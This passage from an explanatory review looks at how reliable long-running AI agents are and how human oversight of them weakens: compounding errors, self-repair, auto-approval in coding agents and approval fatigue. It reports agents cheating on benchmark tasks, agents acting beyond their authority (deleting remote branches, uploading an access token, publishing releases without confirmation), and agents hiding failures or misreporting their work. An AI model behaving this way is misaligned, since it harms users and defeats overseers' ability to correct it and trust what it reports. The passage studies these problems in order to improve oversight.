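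Sinha and colleagues use the term *self-conditioning* for a model's tendency to make more errors when its history already contains its own errors. They suggest that this comes from training on text prediction, because the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Larger models are better at predicting the most likely continuation, which would explain why size helps with long histories but not with histories that contain errors.

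A model would have the same entirely correct history if an overseer replaced every wrong answer as soon as it appeared. Each correction fixes the total and removes an example of failure from the model's input, and both benefits end when the overseer leaves.

### Self-conditioning and plain arithmetic

Long runs can also go wrong without self-conditioning, even if the model is as reliable at the last step as at the first. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what came before, a run of n steps is flawless with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 steps and 13% for 200. Half of all runs are flawless at a length of ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues use this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

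As an invented example of self-conditioning, suppose the error rate starts at 1% and each mistake in the history raises it by one percentage point. If the model has made m mistakes on average, its average chance of a mistake at the next step is 1% × (1 + m). So 1 + m grows by 1% per step, and after n steps the average number of mistakes is 1.01ⁿ − 1.

| Steps | Flawless runs in both cases | Average mistakes, constant 1% | Average mistakes with self-conditioning |
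|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 13% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 300 | 5% | 3.0 | 18.8 |

Self-conditioning can only begin after the first mistake, so the share of flawless runs is the same in both cases, and a test that counts flawless runs can't detect it. A record of the agent's work under correction can't reveal it either. If an overseer immediately replaced every wrong answer in the history, this agent would average three mistakes in 300 steps, and no one could tell from the log that it would make about 19 without correction.

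The importance of self-conditioning is harder to judge in practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 48% of the failures in household tasks, 33% in online shopping and 20% in general research questions resembled self-conditioning. Typically, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. However, an agent may also repeat itself because it can't find anything better to do, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

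### Reasoning first and reading less history

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3's *thinking* mode, in which the model has been trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary Gemma3 models that were only asked to work step by step still got worse as the planted errors increased.

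Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than likely continuations, so it may weaken the tendency to continue a bad pattern. The thinking models also received their earlier answers without the reasoning behind them, which may have reduced the influence of earlier turns.

A 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and a shorter window helped more, which fits the second explanation. Hiding earlier turns works for a running sum because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word, whereas each step in searching a codebase depends on more than the step before it.

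Asking the models to check their earlier totals at each turn was less successful. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks soon filled the space available for the history. The thinking models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers also helped little.

A mistake can do lasting damage even if it doesn't make further mistakes more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with thinking turned off, process 400 records and number each one. In 20 undisturbed runs, or 8,000 steps, it never miscounted. In 20 new runs, Serval added 10 to one number in the model's own earlier output, and the model continued from the wrong number every time. Every later step was correct by Sinha and colleagues' scoring, since the model kept adding 1, but every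 later number was 10 too high. Errors compound the same way in the proof of the εT² bound, where one mistake spoils the rest of the run.

When Serval put a reminder of the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps. The experiment doesn't show whether a single reminder would have been enough.

Help can also cause errors. The model had to recognise records it had already seen, so in one version Serval listed the earlier records before every step. The model then recognised them more reliably, but it miscounted at least once in each of the 20 runs. Blocks of irrelevant text had the same effect on its counting. An overseer who comments at every step may therefore prevent some errors and cause others, and the errors caused by the comments would stop when the comments stop.

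### Carrying out MD5 in 196 steps

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested whether a model could carry out a long chain of dependent steps without error, using MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a 32-character code called the *digest*. MD5 starts with four fixed numbers and updates them in 64 rounds. An error in any round changes the digest, and the model can't guess the right one.

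In the basic version, ordinary software tools did the arithmetic. The model had to call them in the right order and carry the four numbers from one call to the next, changing their positions after each round. A complete run takes 196 calls: two to set up, three for each of the 64 rounds and two to finish. At 99% accuracy per call, only 14% of runs would succeed.

The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. With one hosting provider, it completed 34 runs and got 21 right, or 62%. Another 71 runs there ended without a digest, because the model stopped early or got stuck in a loop, or because Pai and Xian abandoned the run during development. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 20%. By the pⁿ formula, a success rate of 62% corresponds to one fatal error in about 400 calls, and 20% to one in about 120. With a second provider, the same model completed only two of 73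 runs and got both wrong.

Returning the model's earlier reasoning to it at every turn helped most. Without this, runs usually broke down within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same words in the model's visible messages instead of its separate reasoning channel didn't help. Some providers reject input in that channel, which is one reason the same model can succeed with one provider and fail with another.

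This seems to conflict with the running-sum experiment, where the thinking models did well without their earlier reasoning, but in that task the last answer always contains the latest total. In MD5, the model rearranges the four numbers between calls, so its reasoning may be the only place they appear in the right order. An agent probably benefits from losing old mistakes as long as it keeps a record of where it is in the task.

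In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the software tools. It did each calculation three times, and the majority answer counted. The vote removed most of the arithmetic errors, which usually came from subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³². It did not reduce mistakes in carrying the four numbers forward, which caused most of the failures. Some long runs also skipped rounds 40 to 47, and all of those failed.

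In the failed runs that Pai and Xian traced, one wrong number made everything after it wrong. The agent had little chance of noticing, because the tools accept any number and return a plausible result. Mistakes in practical tasks are often easier to notice, because a program may crash or a web page may show an error message.

### Whether agents have a half-life

Another way to look for compounding is to compare how often agents succeed at short and long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reports each agent's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.

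*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation for such results, which is that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a two-hour half-life would succeed at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. It would reach 80% on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. If this is right, agents are no more likely to fail late in a task than early on, which is inconsistent with self-conditioning.

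In February 2026, however, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an additional number, k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is lower, and rises if k is higher. The estimate was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the two assumptions lead to quite different predictions:

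| | Constant failure rate | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on four-hour tasks | 25% | 35% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |
| Longest tasks with 99% success | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |

The last row matters most to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, but it is also the least certain. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve does, and Ord notes that METR's curve puts the 99% horizon about twenty times as high.

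There is a more basic problem with reading these curves as the history of a single task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can look like a falling failure rate, even if the rate is constant within every task. For instance, suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and eight hours on the other half:

| Task length | Harder half | Easier half | Average |
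|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% |

If the failure rate were constant and matched the 71%, the agent would succeed on 6% of eight-hour tasks, but it succeeded on 25%. Nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easier half, and this is the only reason it seems to become more reliable as tasks get longer.

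An agent's chance of success varies between METR tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, only about 3% of tasks would have the same result in all of METR's usual six runs.

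Zhao shows that repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. With a constant failure rate, doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing a two-hour task once. In the example above, both runs of a one-hour task succeed 25% of the time in the harder half and 84% in the easier half. The average is 55%, the same as for a single two-hour task. If the second hour of a task were riskier than the first, two successes at the one-hour task would be more likely than one success at the two-hour task.

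Zhao applied this test to METR's public records and found no clear sign of a falling failure rate in any model. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five of the strongest models pointed to a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had started at different times. In the newer release, the results for nine of the ten strongest models pointed to a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured.

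Compounding errors would produce a rising rate. The rise could also mean that long tasks are harder in other ways, since a two-hour task differs from a one-hour task in more than length. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but get steadily harder beyond that. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

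Newer measurements don't settle the matter. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. The page also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks in June. The model's horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR regarded neither figure as robust.

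### How often agents repair their own errors

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined what happened after individual mistakes, which success rates don't show. It used ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 errors. In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, then typed the airport code there. It noticed the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that.

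Two language models independently marked the errors in each run, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as repaired if the agent removed it or worked around it before the run ended, without outside help. Agents repaired 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, and 32.8% in web tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Errors per run | Errors repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
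|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | desktop | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | desktop | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | desktop | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | web | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share, so it left a third as many unrepaired. The difference in repair rates was just as large on tasks where all three desktop models had made errors. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer errors unrepaired because it made fewer.

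The low rate for web tasks is harder to interpret. A different model did those tasks with different software, and the researchers had less evidence of repairs because the recordings contained no screenshots. Newer models have replaced all four in the table, and the gap between the two Claude models suggests that current agents may repair more.

The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although the slowest took 78 and 48. When agents showed signs of noticing an error, they typically did so about one step after making it. In 172 of the 725 repairs, they showed no sign of noticing, and the error disappeared as they carried on with the task. For example, an agent might stop switching between two product pages and choose the right product.

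An agent that had already repaired one error repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues think the first repair may teach the agent what to do. But the comparison favours errors of the same type, since the agent has already shown it can repair them. The first repair also didn't stop the agent from making the same kind of mistake again. These findings need not contradict the results on self-conditioning, because Sinha and colleagues' planted histories contained wrong answers but no repairs.

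### Repairs and success

Errors occurred in 727 of the runs with a recorded outcome. The agent completed the task in 60.0% of these runs if it repaired every error, 18.0% if it repaired some and 20.6% if it repaired none. These figures are correlations, and there are several reasons not to read them as the effect of repairing errors:

- An easy task makes it more likely both that the agent repairs its errors and that it succeeds.
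- A run with only one error can't fall into the "some" group, so that group contains runs with at least two. More errors may be a sign of a harder task, which could hide a benefit from partial repair.
- A run may end because the agent has run out of time or given up, which also leaves its latest error unrepaired.

Measuring the effect of human corrections would require restarting many runs from the same error and having someone repair it in half of them. Even with a complete set of repairs, 40% of runs still failed.

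Self-repair weakens the εT² argument, because a mistake that the agent repairs in two steps takes up only two steps, however long the run is. But an error that the agent never repairs can still affect the rest of the run, so the quadratic part of the loss shrinks without disappearing.

The earlier worked example, with one mistake in a thousand steps, shows by how much. Suppose that the agent repairs 54.8% of its mistakes after two bad steps and never repairs the rest:

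| Steps in the run | No repairs | 54.8% repaired after two steps | One-in-ten chance of recovery at every bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 bad steps | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 18.8 bad steps | 9.0 | 1.9 |

Repairing just over half the errors cuts the loss by about half, but doubling the length of the run still nearly quadruples the loss. In the last column, where the agent can eventually recover from any error, doubling the length only about doubles the loss. The share of errors that an agent never repairs therefore matters more in long runs than how quickly it repairs the others. ReInBench gives only an upper limit for that share, because the agent might have repaired more errors in a longer run.

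### Deciding which errors need a person

If agents repair about half their errors within a few steps, an overseer who intervenes every time wastes much of the effort. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, a program that predicts whether an agent will repair an error. Its input is the task and up to five steps, ending with the error. Several classifiers, trained on past errors, each estimate the chance that the error will remain. A language model also makes a prediction, and ReCoF learns how much weight to give each classifier depending on that prediction.

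Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 120 errors in the test set and left 53 of them unrepaired. Judging by the published accuracy figures, ReCoF flagged about 57 errors, including about 40 of those 53. Picking 57 errors at random would have caught about 25 of the 53. If a person successfully repaired every flagged error, the share left unrepaired would fall from 44% to 11%, and the person would have to step in for fewer than half of the errors. ReCoF flagged a smaller share of the unrepaired errors for the other two desktop models, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59% for Kimi K2.5.

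Duan and colleagues made all these predictions on recordings and never carried out an intervention, so they don't know whether a person's help would have arrived in time or confused an agent that was already correcting itself. ReCoF was also given the location of each error. In practice, something would first have to detect the error, and the agents' own behaviour isn't a reliable signal, since they sometimes repair errors without appearing to notice them.

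An overseer needs to know which actions are hard to undo, as well as how likely the agent is to repair its own errors. An agent that enters the wrong date in a form can change it two steps later, but the repair may come too late if the agent has already submitted the form. An overseer with limited time might do better to check a few actions that are hard to undo, even if the agent rarely gets them wrong, than to wait for errors that the agent seems unlikely to repair.

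## Developers who stop approving each action of a coding agent

An overseer with limited time can check a few risky actions and let the rest go ahead. Many developers already face this choice. Anthropic's Claude Code normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can switch to automatic approval.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how people who signed up after 19 September 2025 changed their habits:

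| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn here is everything the agent does after a user's message until it stops, which may be dozens of actions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that oversight changes form rather than disappearing.

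However, more interruptions don't necessarily mean more corrections. Users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in only 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled. Users also interrupted because the agent was too slow, or because they had enough help and wanted to carry on alone. If the same share holds for experienced users, they supply context or correct the agent partway through about 3% of turns.

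Experienced users may also have longer turns, which give them more opportunities to interrupt. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a message from a novice at the task led to about 5 actions, and a message from an expert led to about 12. If turns lengthen similarly as people get used to Claude Code, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times, so the rate per action would fall even though the rate per turn rises.

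Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude. People also seem less involved in difficult work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier used to measure involvement sometimes detected it where there was none.

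### How often the agent asks

An agent can make up for some of the lost oversight by asking when it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before acting (11%). Anthropic warns that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask at the right moment.

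Newer data from outside Anthropic look less reassuring. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns and users interrupted it in 4.5%, so users interrupted more often than the agent asked, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising but don't explain it. Their volunteers may work differently from other users, and the two research teams may have counted questions differently.

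Most corrections came after the agent had finished a turn. Users rejected the work, reported a failure or asked for changes after about 46% of their prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. Measuring oversight only by approvals and interruptions would therefore miss most of it.

### Why this does not show that withdrawal is harmless

At Anthropic, people intervened less and the agent succeeded more. But the models, the users and the tasks all changed during the period covered by the field data, and any of these changes could have reduced the need for help.

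Anthropic released new models in those months. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so results might have improved as interventions fell even if all the interventions that people dropped had been useful. Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45, without a jump at each new release. This suggests that users' habits changed as well as the models, but it doesn't show whether the new habits were safe.

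Users with 750 sessions are unusual, because reaching that number within five months of signing up takes about five sessions a day. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have quit long before then, which would leave mostly people for whom it worked well in the most experienced group. The number of users also doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

The work changed too. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of an average session rose by 27%. At any one time, a developer might also approve everything automatically in a throwaway prototype but check every command on a live database. Comparing the two would make automatic approval look safer than it is. Nobody assigned the level of oversight at random, and Anthropic doesn't compare the damage done in sessions with and without approval.

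The same problem affects evidence that points the other way. Baumann and colleagues used a program to check code for security flaws before and after each commit (a saved set of changes). Commits in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents both contributed and 0.12 when people wrote everything. Weaker scrutiny could explain the difference, but so could the kinds of project in which people let an agent write all the code. The agent's share of the code also doesn't measure how closely anyone watched, since users objected to its work about equally often in all three groups.

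Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, for cases in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 cases they found, 90.5% caused the developer only extra effort or a loss of trust, and 11 did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent exceeded its authority, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting unsaved work.

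Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents are safe on their own, because the developers may have caught the problems before they spread. The logs showed a resolution in only 1,504 cases. The agent fixed the problem after an objection in 91.5% of these and unprompted in 3.0%, and the developer took over in the rest. The 3.0% does not measure how often agents correct themselves, because a case counted only if somebody objected, so errors that the agent quietly repaired would usually be missing.

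In cases that caused damage, the effects reached beyond the code more often when developers used agents from the command line, where they tend to delegate larger tasks. The damage affected the wider project in 31% of these command-line cases, compared with 13% for agents built into a code editor, and outside systems in 8% compared with 2%. The agents and tasks differed between the two settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervision either.

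### What the approvals were catching

The protection a developer loses by switching off approval depends on how well the approvals worked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. They may accept so many because the agent rarely proposes anything bad, or because they click without reading, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*.

Smaller studies suggest that fatigue is common. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. Developers who no longer read the prompts have already stopped using them to correct the agent, so switching the prompts off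 changes little.

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't always help, since the prompt may not show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script. The paper examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31, with some overlap. These figures come only from cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes trouble.

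The 7% of prompts that users don't accept may still matter a great deal, because one refusal that prevents a harmful action could justify hundreds of routine approvals. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents went beyond what a user intended. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are lines of work stored on a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster.

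Interruptions may not fully replace these refusals. If users turned down 7% of prompts at random, a turn with two prompts would contain a refusal about 14% of the time, which is more than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt for any reason. Refusals probably cluster in a few troublesome turns, which would narrow the gap. But an interruption may also come too late to stop the agent from deleting the branches, whereas a refusal would prevent it.

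### A controlled comparison of permission systems

A fair test would give different people different kinds of oversight over the same agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came close to this. In the study, 113 people with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. The assistant always proposed the same actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

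One group approved or rejected every action. A second had a model review the actions, an option that some coding agents now offer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

Going by the published counts and differences, people who approved every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with about 54% with automatic review and 40% with standing rules. The 20-percentage-point gap between individual approval and standing rules has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points.

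Rules automatically allowed few of the unrequested actions that went ahead. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so the assistant still requested permission for most such actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead in this group.

The group with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet it approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. Yan's experiment can't show why, since the three systems differed in several ways, but it suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to restore attention. The trained overseer in *The Oversight Game* did reserve its checks for risky steps, but the game's scenarios made those steps easier to spot.

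The experiment covered one simulated day, so it can't show how people's attention changes over hundreds of sessions. Its participants also weren't developers. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), there is little evidence on whether careful code reviewers are just as careful with an agent's permission requests.

### Checking the work afterwards

Someone who lets an agent work alone can still check the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, used a web browser to complete tasks and listed its steps with short explanations and screenshots.

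In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The agent and its user added the right pizza to an online basket in eight of nine completed attempts. But when they calculated how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got to the right answer.

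The second study replaced the long list of steps with three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach looked reasonable, even though the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one of the steps.

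For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the original display and linked each item to the relevant step. Every participant judged four finished tasks with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
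| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time and slightly raised accuracy, but it did not help participants catch more errors. Based on the published averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose only because they accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the old display. The new display also made them more confident when they were wrong, which could discourage them from checking again.

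These participants knew their job was to find errors, and they had about five minutes for each task. Several said they would put in less effort in everyday use. On the other hand, developers can run tests on an agent's code, a check these participants lacked.

### When weak oversight becomes training data

Careless approval could also make later versions of an agent worse, if its developer uses approvals as a sign of good work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this might happen:

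1. As an agent does more of the work, its overseer gets less practice and loses track of what is going on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the person is then least prepared when the machine most needs help.
2. A tired or inattentive overseer approves plans that merely sound convincing.
3. The developer counts these approvals as successes and trains the next version to earn more of them.
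4. The new version produces confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to approve. Its overseers look even less closely, and the cycle continues.

Suppose one in ten of an agent's proposed actions exceeds its instructions. A careful overseer refuses nine out of ten of these and nothing else, so about 1% of the approved actions are bad. A tired overseer refuses only one in ten of them, so about 9% are bad. An agent that learns to copy the actions the tired overseer approved will exceed its instructions nearly as often as before. But the approval rate rises from 91% with the careful overseer to 99% with the tired one, so anyone who judges the agent by its intervention rate would think it had improved.

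Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop and cite evidence for its separate parts. In some studies, people preferred models that flattered them. In others, users gave good ratings to conversations that left them with a less accurate view of reality. Other work found that some agents concealed failures, for instance by inventing files. None of this research compares an agent trained on careful approvals with one trained on careless ones.

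The best experimental support comes from robotics, where Zhu and colleagues found that a robot learnt less when people took over late than when they took over promptly. Worse oversight can therefore produce a worse policy, but their experiment doesn't show that a worse policy then makes its overseers less attentive.

Some field data are also consistent with the argument. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them concerned agents that ignored explicit constraints or misreported their own work. They suggest that training may reward working code and finished tasks more than obedience and honest reporting, which are harder to measure. This could happen even with attentive overseers, so the trend is weak evidence for the loop.

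The loop's strength also depends on how much developers train agents on users' approvals rather than on test results or judgements from other models, which don't get tired. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the move towards feedback from models but see it as a further loss of human correction.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, often faster than anyone can follow. They think better explanations would help but not solve the problem, because they doubt that a tired person would read them closely. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives some support to that doubt, since a clearer display didn't help people catch more errors.

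One proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the overseer catches. If the overseer misses too many, the employer can arrange a break or more training. The test would also help show whether corrections are rare because the agent needs few or because the overseer has stopped making them.

### What an agent learns from being corrected

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from accurate corrections. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied language models that ask unnecessary questions. Each task contained a short request, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a list of three items. The model was supposed to act if only one item fitted the request, and otherwise to ask which one the user meant. When only one item fitted, four of the five models still asked a question in 84–90% of cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so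 in 36%.

A fixed rule with access to the right answer, rather than a person, made the corrections. Two people judged samples of the rule's decisions without seeing its verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Zavattari and colleagues used the corrections to train each model in two ways. *Copying* used behavioural cloning on the corrected actions and could change every layer. The *localized edit* used the same data but changed only a band of layers around the point where adjusting one internal signal could make the model act instead of asking.

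A trained model passed if it needed at most half as many interventions, cut the simulated overseer's workload by at least half, kept its general abilities, and lost no more than about 10% of its useful questions.

| Model | Copying the corrections | Localized edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | failed all three runs: lost 11–14 useful questions per 100 | passed all three |
| gemma-2-2b | passed its only run | failed: stopped asking altogether |
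| OLMo-3-7B | passed all three | failed all three: lost 12–15 useful questions per 100 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | passed two of three | failed all three: lost 51–92 useful questions |
| Phi-4 | passed all three | passed one of three |

Copying cut the overseer's workload by 78–86% on Qwen, but the model had learnt to ask less in general, including when it needed to. It also began repeating questions that the user had already answered, in 9–15 of every 100 tasks. Copying worked better than the localized edit on gemma, OLMo-3 and Mistral-Nemo. After the edit, gemma acted on every ambiguous request without asking, so it would have scored perfectly on a measure that counted only needless questions.

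Zavattari and colleagues twice wrote down a rule for predicting when the localized edit would work, and both rules failed on new models. For now, a developer has to try both methods and check whether the model still asks useful questions. The models tested were small and the setting was very simple, but the risk matters for coding agents too. A developer who no longer approves each action relies more on the agent to ask when an instruction is unclear, and training it to interrupt less could also stop it from asking questions that are still needed.

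An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions didn't solve the problem either, and with Qwen it increased the overseer's workload in all three runs. Zavattari and colleagues had more success with a program that monitored Qwen's internal signals and stepped in when the model was about to ask about a request that the signals indicated was clear. Total failures fell by 74–83%, and the model lost only two to four of about 93 useful questions. But the program doesn't change the model, so the needless questions would return if somebody switched the program off.
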